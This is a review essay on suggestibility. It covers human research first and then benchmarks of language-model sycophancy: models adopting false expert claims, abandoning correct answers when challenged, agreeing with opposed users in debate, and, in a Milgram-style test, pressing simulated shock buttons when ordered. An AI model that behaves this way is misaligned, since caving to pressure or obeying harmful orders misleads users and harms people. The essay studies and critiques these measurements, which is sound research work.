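The correlations are also consistent with a very weak general tendency to yield. Of the 36 correlations among the nine tests, 32 were positive, and the average was 0.07. An average that high would be very unlikely in a sample of this size if the tests were unrelated. However, the students took eight of the tests with the same experimenter in the laboratory part of the study, so the correlations could instead reflect how much each student wanted to cooperate that day.

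Tasso did test a model with one general factor but rejected it because no test was significantly related to the factor. This is a weak reason because the software expressed each test's relationship to the factor as a multiple of the odour test's, which was almost zero. Dividing by such a small and uncertain number makes every result uncertain. Tasso tried other reference tests in a two-factor model and reports that the results did not change. On a standardized scale, interrogative suggestibility was most strongly related to the general factor (0.57), followed by persuasibility (0.39) and conformity (0.30), so a weak tendency common to the three social tests remains possible.

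### Direct and indirect suggestion

The distinction between primary and secondary suggestibility combines two differences. The primary tests were open and mostly concerned movement, while the secondary tests were hidden and mostly concerned sensation. A low correlation between them could come from either difference.

Polczyk returned to Boris Sidis's 1898 distinction between direct and indirect suggestion, which depends only on whether the person knows that someone is trying to influence them. In indirect suggestion, a question or procedure hides the attempt. The Gudjonsson scale is indirect because the tester presents it as a memory test.

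Polczyk gave five longer, standardized tests to 118 adults in two sessions totalling about four hours. Two of the tests were direct. In the Harvard scale, people are hypnotised and then given 12 suggestions, for example that they cannot say their own name. The Barber scale uses eight similar suggestions without hypnosis.

The three indirect tests covered different areas. The Gudjonsson scale concerned memory, and the Sensory Suggestibility Scale concerned perception. The sensory scale had 24 trials in which participants were led to believe that a device was producing a stimulus, such as a light getting brighter, when it was not. In the Emotional Dialogs Test, participants read that some short written conversations contained subtle signs of aggression and then rated the aggression in each, though 15 contained no such signs.

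Polczyk also reports each test's reliability, which allows the same correction as for Yield and Shift.

| Tests | Observed correlation | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and Barber (both direct) | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Sensory and dialogues (both indirect) | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Sensory and Gudjonsson (both indirect) | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Dialogues and Gudjonsson (both indirect) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Six pairs of one direct and one indirect test | −0.12 to 0.11 | −0.16 to 0.15 |

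The two direct tests seem to measure nearly the same thing, although they contain similar suggestions. The direct and indirect tests are almost unrelated, even after correcting for unreliability.

Polczyk's confirmatory factor analysis supported two uncorrelated factors, one direct and one indirect, but the evidence for the indirect factor is much weaker. People who found aggression in harmless dialogues were no more likely than others to accept leading questions. The factor model also gave one test a negative amount of random error, which is impossible. Polczyk attributes this mainly to the small sample, but the correlations are also a likely cause. If all three indirect tests reflected one factor, the correlation between the dialogues and the Gudjonsson scale should have been at least 0.06 (0.27 × 0.23), but it was slightly below zero. The shortfall is small enough to be chance, but there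 is little evidence of a common factor.

Indirect tests may not form a single group even when they all concern the senses. *The Construct of Sensory Suggestibility* (Perez, 2006) used eight tests of touch, hearing, sight and smell. Neither one factor nor several could explain the results, and none of the tests correlated with hypnotisability.

How openly a suggestion is made may also matter less when the subject matter stays the same. Polczyk cites a 2006 study with Pasek that found a positive correlation between direct and indirect suggestibility when both kinds of suggestion concerned bodily experiences. The near-zero correlations in the table may therefore partly reflect the difference between feeling one's arm stiffen and remembering a story.

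### The 2025 meta-analysis

The largest summary of this evidence is a meta-analysis by Stein, Faerman and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting the domain of suggestion*. They registered their plan in advance and collected 55 correlations between suggestibility scales from 18 studies of adults. They then averaged the correlations for each combination of direct and indirect scales.

| Combination | Number of correlations | Average correlation |
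|---|---|---|
| Direct with direct | 37 | 0.62 |
| Indirect with indirect | 5 | 0.73 |
| Direct with indirect | 13 | 0.07 |

The average of all 55 correlations was 0.50, but this doesn't by itself show a strong general factor, because the average depends on how many correlations of each kind researchers happened to publish. Two-thirds of them compared one direct scale with another, and a collection with more mixed pairs would have had a much lower average.

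At face value, the table shows two separate tendencies, each quite consistent across tests. The first and last rows support this, but the middle row does not.

Four of the five indirect correlations are between the two versions of the Gudjonsson scale, which differ mainly in the story. They averaged 0.86, from four small samples with 141 people in total. People who yield after hearing about a robbery therefore also tend to yield after hearing about a bicycle accident, but this is closer to evidence of the scale's reliability than of a tendency that extends across different tests. The fifth correlation is the only one between different kinds of indirect test. It was 0.23, between the sensory and Gudjonsson scales among Polczyk's participants.

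The direct correlations have a milder version of the same problem. Many of the studies gave people the same scale twice, once with hypnosis and once without. Stein and colleagues found higher correlations when both sittings used the same scale or took place on the same day. People may remember their first responses and try to be consistent, or a cooperative mood may affect both scores. The 0.62 is therefore probably too high an estimate for two different direct tests on different days. The relationship still seems secure. *Imaginative Suggestibility and Hypnotizability* also describes a high correlation between responses with and without hypnosis, and adds that people respond almost as much without hypnosis.

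The near-zero correlation between direct and indirect scales is based on 13 correlations from only three studies, with 282 participants altogether, and eight of the correlations appear to come from Polczyk's sample alone. Stein and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.12, but this treats the correlations as independent. A single correlation of 0.07 among 282 people would have an interval from about −0.05 to 0.19. Even so, the evidence makes a strong relationship between direct and indirect suggestibility very unlikely.

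Same-day testing cannot explain this low figure, since it tends to raise correlations. Compliance can also affect scores, as when someone taking a hypnosis test lowers their arm just to oblige the experimenter, without feeling that it has become heavy. Stein and colleagues found only one study that corrected for such responses. They consider the problem worse on interrogative scales, where compliance is mostly impossible to tell from a real response to the suggestion. If the same people had complied on both kinds of test, that would have raised the mixed correlation. Since that correlation is nearly zero, either compliance had very little effect on at least one kind of test, or different people complied on each.

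Other evidence separates direct from interrogative suggestibility. Stein and colleagues cite studies in which people with lower intelligence scores were more suggestible on interrogative tests but not on direct ones. Patients with dissociative disorders tend to score high on direct tests and normally on interrogative ones, while patients with psychosis show the reverse. A single tendency to yield could not easily produce both patterns.

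The comparison between direct and indirect scales is not quite the right one for studying compliance, because direct tests largely measure whether a person can experience a suggested effect, such as a paralysed arm. Someone who does poorly on them may still yield readily to social pressure. The meta-analysis makes a single trait covering every response to suggestion implausible, but it contains no conformity or persuasion tests, so it cannot show whether people who accept leading questions also conform to groups or defer to experts. Tasso, Pérez and colleagues later published the nine-test study as *Hypnotic Responsiveness and Nonhypnotic Suggestibility* (2020). Stein and colleagues object that most of its non-hypnotic tests were indirect and had very poor measurement properties.

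### False-memory tasks

The same question arises in research on false memory: is a person who is easy to mislead in one way easy to mislead in others? Some false memory tasks involve misleading suggestions and others are only designed to make mistakes likely, so they do not all measure suggestibility, let alone compliance.

In *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, Nichols and Loftus (2019) recruited 373 students, most of whom completed all three tasks. For the misinformation task, students watched a silent video of an electrician stealing from a client's home. They then read an account with four false details, such as the electrician drinking Pepsi instead of Coke, and took a test on the video.

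In the word-list task, participants saw lists of related words, such as "note", "sound" and "piano", and later judged whether a related word that was not on the list, such as "music", had appeared. In the third task, they heard a series of simple actions, some of which they performed and others they imagined. A week later they imagined more actions, and a week after that they tried to remember which ones they had originally heard or performed.

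Only eight of the 297 students who took the misinformation task resisted every false detail. But a student's errors on one task only weakly predicted their errors on another. The correlations between the misinformation and word-list tasks ranged from 0.11 to 0.17, depending on how strictly the researchers defined a false memory. Only three of the 24 correlations between the misinformation and imagination tasks were statistically significant, and the highest was 0.15. The highest correlation between the word-list and imagination tasks was 0.19.

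Confidence was much more consistent across tasks than error was. Students who were confident in their answers about the false words also tended to be confident about the imagined actions, with a correlation of 0.59. They answered both sets of questions on the same day and on the same five-point scale, which probably raised the correlation. Between tasks from different days, the correlations for confidence were only 0.11 and 0.19. Habits in using a response scale can therefore look like a general trait when researchers test people in one sitting.

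*False Memory Tasks Do Not Reliably Predict Other False Memories* (Patihis, Frenda and Loftus, 2018) reported similar results earlier. Among 202 students, false memories in a misinformation task did not predict those in tasks using suggestion, imagination or emotion. In a second experiment, 163 adults completed tasks using misinformation, word lists and false news stories, and again there was no consistent relationship between false memories across the tasks.

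The exceptions are mostly in unusual groups. Nichols and Loftus describe studies in which people who reported alien abductions or past lives made more word-list errors than comparison groups. They suggest that different kinds of false memory may be more closely related in people who are extremely prone to one kind. An ordinary sample of students would contain few such people.

### Evidence for a general tendency

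The best-known argument for a general tendency comes from research on persuasion that Irving Janis and Carl Hovland led at Yale in the 1950s. Their 1959 book *Personality and Persuasibility* proposed that some people are easier to persuade than others, whatever the topic. In one study, students read messages on several unrelated subjects and later read messages arguing the opposite, which helped to separate persuasibility from a preference for one side. Students who changed their opinions on one subject tended to do so on others, although the correlations were modest.

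This is evidence that persuasibility extends across topics. But the students faced the same kind of pressure each time, a written message followed by a questionnaire. Polczyk describes a 1964 study by Moore that varied the kind of pressure. Moore measured how far people changed their opinions after being given false information about their peers' views, how easily they were persuaded, and how far they thought a stationary light had moved. None of the correlations among these measures was significant. So people who are easily persuaded by written messages on many topics may not be especially responsive to other kinds of influence.

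Questionnaires give stronger support for a general factor. The Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale contains statements about oneself, such as "I am easily influenced by other people's opinions". *Italian adaptation of the Multidimensional Iowa Suggestibility Scale (MISS)* (Liuzza, 2024) analysed a 46-item version covering advertising, persuasion, conformity to friends and physical reactions such as jumpiness after a scary film. In a second sample of 277 people, the correlations between these four parts ranged from 0.25 to 0.54. The best model had a general factor and a separate factor for each part. The general factor accounted for 54% of the variation the items shared, compared with 47% in the first sample of 345 people.

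These correlations are much higher than those between Tasso's behavioural tests. Self-reports may capture a real general tendency that short laboratory tests miss, since people can draw on years of experience. But they may also reflect a general self-image, because people who think they are gullible will probably say so in answer to many different questions, whether or not they are right. The mixed results for the Gudjonsson compliance questionnaire give reason to doubt that self-image matches behaviour.

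Another possible cause is acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items regardless of their content. The original Italian translation had 64 items, and disagreeing counted as suggestible on only two of them. Liuzza then removed two statements about differing from one's friends because they correlated poorly with the total score. These appear to be the same two items. If so, agreement always counts as suggestibility in the final version, and habitual agreement would raise the scores on all four parts.

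Acquiescence might be a weak form of general compliance, although a person loses nothing by agreeing with a printed statement and may be under no pressure to do so. Psychologists have also disputed whether acquiescence is general. In a 1965 review, Leonard Rorer argued that there was little good evidence for a consistent style of agreeing across questionnaires.

### Stability over time

A person can respond consistently to one test for years but respond differently to others. Stable scores on one test are therefore evidence of individual differences, but not necessarily of differences in a general tendency to yield.

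Melinder, Scullin and colleagues (2007), in *The stability and generalizability of young children's suggestibility over a 44-month interval*, retested children at about age seven with a picture-book counterpart of the Gudjonsson scale. Yield and Shift had both fallen markedly since the first test, but total scores at the two ages were moderately correlated, so the children who were more suggestible at the first test tended to remain more suggestible than the others.

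The researchers also found some generality. Children with higher Yield scores were more likely to say yes to misleading tag questions (such as "It was red, wasn't it?") about an event 44 months earlier. These questions concerned a different event and a real memory, but the pressure still came from leading questions.

The word-list task also shows the difference between stability and generality. Nichols and Loftus cite a 2002 study in which people took the task twice, two weeks apart, and their error rates correlated at 0.76. Nichols and Loftus found a correlation of 0.14 between the word-list task and the misinformation task on the simplest measure of error.

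The clearest comparison comes from Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2023), *Weak correlations among 13 episodic memory tasks related to the same public event*. Over 18 months, 213 people completed 13 tasks about one national referendum, including tests of leading questions, eyewitness accuracy and false memories of fake news. Scores on the same task at different times correlated moderately to strongly, but scores on different tasks correlated very weakly. Because every task concerned the same event, a change of subject cannot explain the weak correlations, and differences between the tasks are a more likely cause.

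### How far unreliable tests explain the low correlations

Some of the tests in this literature were unreliable enough to hide a general tendency. In Nichols and Loftus's misinformation task, for example, each student saw only four false details. The researchers did not estimate the task's reliability, but their published figures allow a rough estimate.

On average, students chose the false detail 60% of the time. If every student had the same 60% chance of being misled by each detail, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.245 in the proportion of errors. The actual standard deviation was only slightly larger, at 0.27, which implies a reliability of about 0.24. The word-list task had a reliability of 0.67, so the highest correlation we could expect between the two measures is about 0.40. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.14 for unreliability gives an estimate of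 0.35.

This estimate is very uncertain. Some of the false details were probably more convincing than others, which would make the reliability somewhat higher and the corrected correlation somewhat lower. But the result is compatible with a moderate relationship between the two kinds of false memory, so it would be too strong to conclude that there is none.

Unreliability is a much less convincing explanation for the results of Murphy and colleagues. Scores on their tests correlated moderately or strongly with scores on the same tests at a later date, which could not happen if the tests were mostly noise. If the same people were prone to error on every task, tests this stable should have revealed it. Unreliability also explains little of the gap between direct and indirect suggestion. Polczyk's tests had reliabilities between 0.63 and 0.91, and the correlations between direct and indirect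 tests stayed close to zero after correction for unreliability.

The uncertainty is greatest for the social tests, which are the closest to compliance. Corrected for measurement error, Tasso's correlation of 0.23 between persuasibility and interrogative suggestibility would be about 0.29 if both tests had a reliability of 0.80, but about 0.57 if both reliabilities were 0.40. With only one conformity test, two crime stories and one set of leading questions, it is difficult to distinguish a weak general tendency from a moderate one that the tests measured badly. Telling them apart would require giving the same people several versions of each social test on different days.

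## Testing language models with leading questions and social pressure

Giving people several versions of each test on different days is slow and expensive, but a researcher can easily put thousands of questions to one language model. The researcher can also copy a conversation partway through and continue each copy differently, so that two tests differ only in the pressure applied. This isn't possible with people, because nobody can return a participant to the state they were in before a question.

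Nobody seems to have given a language model the Gudjonsson procedure itself, with its story, 20 questions and fixed criticism. Searches of arXiv, PubMed Central and the wider web found no such study. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used a similar setting, putting open, closed, clarifying, leading and high-pressure questions to simulated legal witnesses. Each question started from an identical copy of the conversation. Open questions drew an average of 89.3 more words than closed ones, and more hedging than leading or high-pressure ones. These scores measure the form of the testimony, not whether the witnesses accepted false suggestions.

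Most tests of models use one kind of influence at a time, and each kind resembles a different human measure.

| Influence | What the model sees | What researchers score | Nearest human measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False suggestion before the answer | A question with a wrong answer attached | Answers that match the suggestion | Yield |
| Challenge after the answer | Its own answer, then an objection | Answers that change | Shift |
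| Sustained argument | Several messages arguing for one side | The position it ends on | Persuasibility |
| Group opinion | Other people's answers, or a report of them | Answers that match the group | Asch's conformity test |
| Stepwise demands | A series of increasingly harmful orders | The last order it carries out | Milgram's obedience experiment |

### False suggestions before the answer

*PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) gave 22 models the same 1,302 multiple-choice questions in two versions. One contained only the question and its four options. The other added a claim by a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, that a particular wrong option was correct. The follow rate, the share of questions on which the model then chose that option, was 4% for GPT-5, 80% for the much older GPT-4 and 94% for a small Qwen 2.5 model.

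GPT-4 answered 72% of the questions correctly in the neutral version, which left out the expert's claim, and 18% when the claim was included. Of its 80% follow rate, 54 points came from questions it had first answered correctly, and 17 points from questions on which it switched from a different wrong answer. The remaining 9 points must come from questions on which GPT-4 had already chosen the option the expert recommended. Chance alone would produce about that many, since GPT-4 got 28% of the questions wrong without the claim and each question had three wrong options.

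Coincidence matters more when the follow rate is low. GPT-5 got 8% of the questions wrong in the neutral version, so about 2.7 points of its 4% follow rate could be questions on which it would have chosen the expert's suggested option anyway. Its accuracy rose slightly when the expert made the false claim, from 92% to 93%.

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared more kinds of suggestion on 56 models with publicly available weights. Each question offered the right answer and one wrong one. The researchers counted a flip when a model preferred the right answer without the suggestion but the wrong one with it. An expert's argument for the wrong answer caused flips in 55% of cases, and a random person's testimonial did so in 46%. When the suggestion came from the user, the rate rose from 17% if the user sounded very unsure to 47%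 if very sure.

As a control, some prompts mentioned that the user was a child or a professor, but nobody in them endorsed an answer. Fewer than 1% of answers flipped. So the flips with the other prompts depended on somebody endorsing an answer, not just on the added social information.

The wording of a suggestion also matters when there is no right answer. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, phrased the same content as either a yes/no question or an assertion. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while assertions scored 24 percentage points higher on the graders' scale. Scores also rose when the user sounded more certain, and "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "the user believes". The graders were AI models, and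 the choice of grader affected the scores much more than the topic did.

A plain yes/no question does not favour either answer, whereas Gudjonsson's question about whether the woman's glasses broke presupposes that she wore glasses. The plain question is better seen as a neutral baseline for the assertion, so answers to it do not show that models resist leading questions.

A model may also agree with an assertion just because it tends to say yes. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) controls for this by nudging models both towards and away from the same answer. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which a model gives that answer under the two nudges. If a model says yes to 60% of questions when the user leans towards yes and 30% when the user leans towards no, it scores log₁₀(60/30), or about 0.30. A model that always said yes would score 0. Most scores across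 six models were positive, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.06 on debate questions, which means it tended to give an answer slightly less often when nudged towards it than when nudged away from it. The method needs no answer key, but it doesn't include a version without a nudge, so the results don't show which of the two nudges had more effect.

### Challenges after the answer

*Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) was an early paper to use "suggestibility" for how models respond when a user questions their answers. The researchers asked Google's Bard chatbot whether the answer it had just given was incorrect, and it retracted the answer and gave a wrong one. This demonstration was informal, but later researchers built benchmarks from the idea.

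*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, on mathematics problems and medical questions. The user objected at one of four strengths. The weakest objection only said that the model was wrong, and the stronger ones successively added a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a fake citation. The objection came after the model's answer in half of the design and before it in the other half.

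Fanous and colleagues found sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, with rates for the three models ranging from 56.71% to 62.47%. In 43.52% of all cases, the model was sycophantic and ended up with a correct answer, while in 14.66% it was sycophantic and ended up with an incorrect one. About three-quarters of the sycophantic cases therefore improved the answer. The rate was higher when the objection came before the model's answer (61.75%) than when it came after (56.52%), which suggests that models are more easily swayed before they have given an answer.

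Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited the benchmark and found two confounds, meaning features that changed along with the one under test. The first was whether the user named an answer. At the two weaker strengths, the objection before the model's answer asked why a particular answer was correct, while the objection after it said only "I think you are wrong are you sure?" The researchers added an objection that came after the model's answer and also named an answer. They could then measure the effect of naming an answer with the timing fixed, and the effect of timing when both objections named an answer.

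| Model and format | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 |

(The figures are changes, in percentage points, in the share of replies that ended on the user's answer. The last timing effect is not statistically significant.)

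Naming an answer had a large effect every time. An earlier objection made two of the models less likely to follow the user, the opposite of what Fanous and colleagues reported. In the free-form test of Llama, naming an answer added 49.5 and 47.5 points for the two weaker levels of objection, but only a few points for the two stronger levels, whose original wording already named an answer. The audit tested small open models, so it does not show how much of the original five-point gap came from naming an answer.

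The distinction matters for comparisons with people because only an objection that names no answer resembles the criticism given before the second round of Gudjonsson's questions. An objection that names an answer adds a new suggestion to the criticism, so it mixes what Shift measures with what Yield measures. The scoring also produces part of the naming effect. When the objection names no answer, a model that gives way counts as following only if it correctly guesses the answer the user has in mind.

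The second confound is the position of an instruction about reply format. Gupta and colleagues took the instruction to answer with a single letter out of the user's objection and put it in the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave way 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, but the effect still differed between models in the free-form test, where the wording stayed the same. Llama gave way 5.1 points less often there, and Qwen3-4B hardly changed. An incidental detail like this could change which of two models looks more compliant.

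Gupta and colleagues also drew 20 replies to each prompt. A model that gives way in 20% of its replies might not do so in its most likely reply to any prompt, so a test that collects only those replies could miss the behaviour.

### Sustained argument

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight recent models 200 questions and then pushed for a particular answer in three increasingly direct messages. They scored each model's final position, excluding conversations in which it had agreed with the user's answer from the start. Repetition added little, since 84.0% of the models' final concessions had begun right after the first push. Rhetoric also added little. Models adopted the user's answer in 15.0% of conversations when the user simply repeated it, 12.9% when the user added a fallacious argument, and 13.2% when the user added an emotional appeal.

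These results seem to conflict with those of De Marez and colleagues, who found that the source and certainty of a suggestion made a large difference. One possible reason is that De Marez and colleagues tested smaller and mostly older models. Another is that even the plainest push used by Yang and colleagues has the user say "I'm actually pretty sure", so an expert or an emotional appeal can add less.

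Models that perform similarly under pressure in a single message can differ after several rounds of it. *GaslightBench* combined easily checked facts with flattery, false citations and other forms of pressure. Leading models were 92–98% accurate when the pressure came in one message, but their results varied widely in four-turn conversations.

None of this tests how models respond to a sustained case for one side. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had another model play a user who discussed 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 assistants. The topics ranged from abortion and pension reform to the shape of the Earth. In the questioning condition, the user pressed the assistant for its opinion over five turns. In the debate condition, the user argued for five turns and never asked what the assistant thought. (The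 researchers call these direct and indirect probing, which has nothing to do with direct and indirect suggestion, since the debating user is open about trying to persuade.)

Each conversation had two versions, one in which the user agreed with a claim and one in which the user disagreed. An assistant was counted as sycophantic on a topic if it ended up on the user's side in both. The median assistant was sycophantic on 50.0% of topics under questioning and 78.9% in debate. The debate rate is about 1.6 times as high, although the paper's abstract says two to three times. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 21.1% under questioning to 86.8% in debate, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 5.3% to 7.9% and Kimi K2 fell from 31.6% to 23.7%.

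Testing both sides is a strength of this design, because an assistant that agrees with two opposed users cannot just be expressing a fixed view. But each copy of the assistant hears a detailed case from only one side, and a reasonable person in that position might also lean towards that side. The scoring may also explain part of the gap. When the assistant was questioned, the judge looked for a stated opinion, but in debates the judge looked for behaviour such as conceding a point, which is easier than declaring an opinion.

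### Group opinion

*A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment* (Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues) adapted Asch's conformity test for GPT-4o by showing it five incorrect answers from peers. GPT-4o had to compare circles, identify brain tumours and make psychiatric assessments from children's drawings. It got everything right without pressure, but its accuracy fell to 50% on circles, 40% on tumours and 0% on drawings when it saw the incorrect answers.

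The researchers conclude that conformity increases with diagnostic uncertainty. But each condition had only 10 trials, so the difference between circles and tumours is a single answer. The drawings do stand out, because accuracy on them was also 0% when only some peers were wrong, compared with 80% on circles and 100% on tumours. Uncertainty may not be the reason, though, since GPT-4o was equally accurate on all three tasks when nobody disagreed with it.

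Other tests only mention what the majority thinks. De Marez and colleagues found that a majority's endorsement caused flips in 21% of cases, much less often than one random person's testimonial. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* compared the challenge "Most people disagree with that answer" with a user's personal doubt. On questions about common misconceptions, citing the majority instead of expressing doubt made little difference to GPT-5.4 mini, which abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers when the user cited the majority and 13.4% when the user expressed doubt. It made a large difference to Qwen 2.5 7B, which abandoned 47.4% and 24.6%.

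### Stepwise demands from an authority

In Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, and 65% continued to the last one. The participants did not know the shocks were fake. In 2026, researchers ran a version of the experiment on 11 open-weight models, using a row of 12 shock buttons. The model had to begin each reply by stating that it had pressed the button or that it refused. If it refused, the simulated experimenter insisted that it continue, up to five times per trial. In 2,640 trials, most models reached or came close to the last button, even though their comments often expressed distress.

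Compliance with authority is one possible explanation, but the model may also be continuing the pattern of earlier presses in the conversation. The experimenter insisted in all eight versions of the test, so the results cannot show how much insistence affected the number of presses. A version with the same buttons but no orders would help separate compliance from pattern continuation. The software also discarded replies that broke the required format and prompted the model again. Some models tended to break the format when they refused, so a refusal could be discarded and replaced by a press.

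### Whether the model knew the answer

A model that changes a correct answer under pressure may be deferring to the user despite knowing better, but if it did not know the answer, following the user may be sensible. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* separated these cases by first asking each question without pressure, in six languages. The user then challenged the model's answer without suggesting another. The following rates are for the questions about common misconceptions and come from the study's published proportions.

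| Model | Changed a correct answer | Changed an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 64% |

All three models changed their answers much more often when their first answer was wrong. Overall, Llama changed 65% of its answers and GPT 31%, but GPT also got more answers right at first. If GPT had been as inaccurate as Llama but kept its own rates of change for right and wrong answers, it would have changed about 44%. So more than a third of the gap between them comes from GPT's higher initial accuracy, and the rest from GPT changing its answers less often at the same level of accuracy.

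When models abandoned an incorrect answer, they switched to the correct one 40–45% of the time. That is close to chance, which is one in three for questions with four options and one in two for questions with three. Calling all these changes deference is therefore misleading, because the user had not suggested an answer to defer to.

The study used a single multiple-choice answer to measure knowledge, and that answer could be a lucky guess. On its second set of questions, which had four options, Llama got about 50% right. If all its wrong answers were blind guesses, about a third of its correct answers would have been lucky. The same calculation for GPT, which got 79.5% right, gives about 9%. Lucky guesses are probably easy to abandon, so a weak model may look more sycophantic than it is.

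Yang and colleagues used a stricter check of whether a model could solve a question. They ran each question in 13 conversations with different kinds of pressure. For each conversation, they used the model's first answers in the other 12 to judge whether it could solve the question. A question counted as solvable if at least 80% of those answers were right, and as unsolvable if at most 20% were. On difficult logic puzzles, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not.

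When two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, repeated the test with maximum reasoning, they solved nearly all the difficult puzzles, and their rates of adopting the user's answer fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. But GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of endorsing users' personal choices, which had no correct answer, barely changed and remained about 90%. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain both kinds of compliance in this model.

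Knowledge is also a matter of degree. De Marez and colleagues call a model's initial preference for the right answer its truth margin, and define it as

log P(right) − log P(wrong),

where P is the probability that the model gives each answer. Pressure reduces the margin by some amount, and the answer flips if the reduction is greater than the original margin. Suppose pressure reduces the margin by 1.0 on two questions. If the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the wrong one 20%, its margin is log(80/20), or 1.39 with natural logarithms. It falls to 0.39, and the right answer still has a probability of about 60%. If the model starts at 60% and 40%, its margin is only 0.41, so it falls to −0.59 and the answer flips. The model is equally sensitive to pressure on both questions, but a test that counts flips records giving way on only one of them.

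This problem resembles the effect of poor memory on Yield. De Marez and colleagues reduced it by keeping only questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in 20 free-form attempts. The model had answered the typical remaining question correctly 19 times.

### Neutral repeats and correct suggestions

Models can also change their answers without pressure, because their output is partly random. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and a researcher makes two copies of each conversation. In one copy, the user says the answer is wrong, and 30 answers change. In the other, the user neutrally asks for the answer again, and 12 change. The difference, 18 percentage points, is a better estimate of the challenge's effect than the full 30%.

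A second model that changed 20 answers under challenge and 2 on the neutral repeat would have the same excess of 18. The first model's answers are less stable, but there is no evidence that it responds more to challenge. With only 100 questions, the excess is also fairly uncertain. Even if all 12 answers that changed on the neutral repeat also changed under challenge, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 26 percentage points.

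Asking again might itself hint that the first answer was wrong. A researcher could check this by also asking the model the original question in a fresh conversation. If answers change more often after a neutral repeat than in a fresh conversation, the request to answer again is probably causing some of the changes. The "plain repetition" in the study by Yang and colleagues has the user repeat the wrong answer, so it is not a neutral repeat.

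A good test also needs correct suggestions. If every suggestion is false, a model that never changes its answer will get a perfect score, even though it would also ignore users who correct its mistakes. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) tested seven assistants with expressions of doubt, appeals to authority, explicit wrong suggestions and correct suggestions. The benchmark has 600 multiple-choice items based on 272 distinct questions, and it words each kind of pressure in three ways. Some assistants were much better than others at accepting correct suggestions while resisting false ones, and assistants that readily changed their answers were not necessarily good at this.

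In the audit by Gupta and colleagues, for example, the user objected to the model's answer, with or without naming an alternative. The percentages are the share of replies that ended with the answer the user had in mind.

| Model | User's answer | Not named | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Wrong | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct | 12.1% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Wrong | 2.0% | 1.0% |
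| Qwen3-4B | Correct | 13.8% | 42.4% |

Naming an answer made Qwen2.5-3B more likely to adopt it whether it was right or wrong, but made Qwen3-4B more likely to adopt it only when it was right. Qwen3-4B's overall naming effect of 14.1 points therefore came from accepting corrections and is not a sign of excessive compliance.

However, the user suggested wrong answers only on questions the model had got right, and correct answers only on questions it had got wrong. Qwen3-4B may have been less sure of its answers to the second group and ready to accept any alternative. To rule this out, the user would also have to suggest a different wrong answer on some of the questions the model had got wrong. Çelebi and colleagues' figures allow this comparison for GPT-4, which was even more willing to accept a wrong answer when it did not know the right one. It followed the expert's false claim on 75% of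 the questions it had first answered correctly, and on about 90% of those where it had first chosen a different wrong answer.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People who take the Gudjonsson test have to rely on their memory of the story. A model would still have the full text available when answering each question. Removing the text would not imitate forgetting, because the model would have no trace of the story. A researcher could replace the story with an incomplete summary, but would then be choosing what the model "forgets", whereas different people forget different details. Most tests of models instead ask about facts learned in training, which is closer to relying on an imperfect memory.

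A model may be unable to use information even when it is in context. In the puzzles from Yang and colleagues, every clue stayed in the conversation, yet models adopted the user's wrong answer 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues, compared with 6.4% when one clue was enough. A difficult problem can therefore leave a model uncertain, much as a forgotten story leaves a person uncertain.

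A challenge can also be real evidence that an answer is wrong. The criticism in the Gudjonsson test contains no information about the answers, because everyone receives it. Real users probably object more often when a model is wrong. Suppose they object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If a model is 60% sure of an answer and the user objects, the probability that the answer is right falls to

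(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%.

The model should then reconsider. But if it had been 99% sure, the probability would fall only to about 96%, and it should keep its answer. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian approach of this general kind to separate sycophantic changes of belief from rational responses to what a user says.

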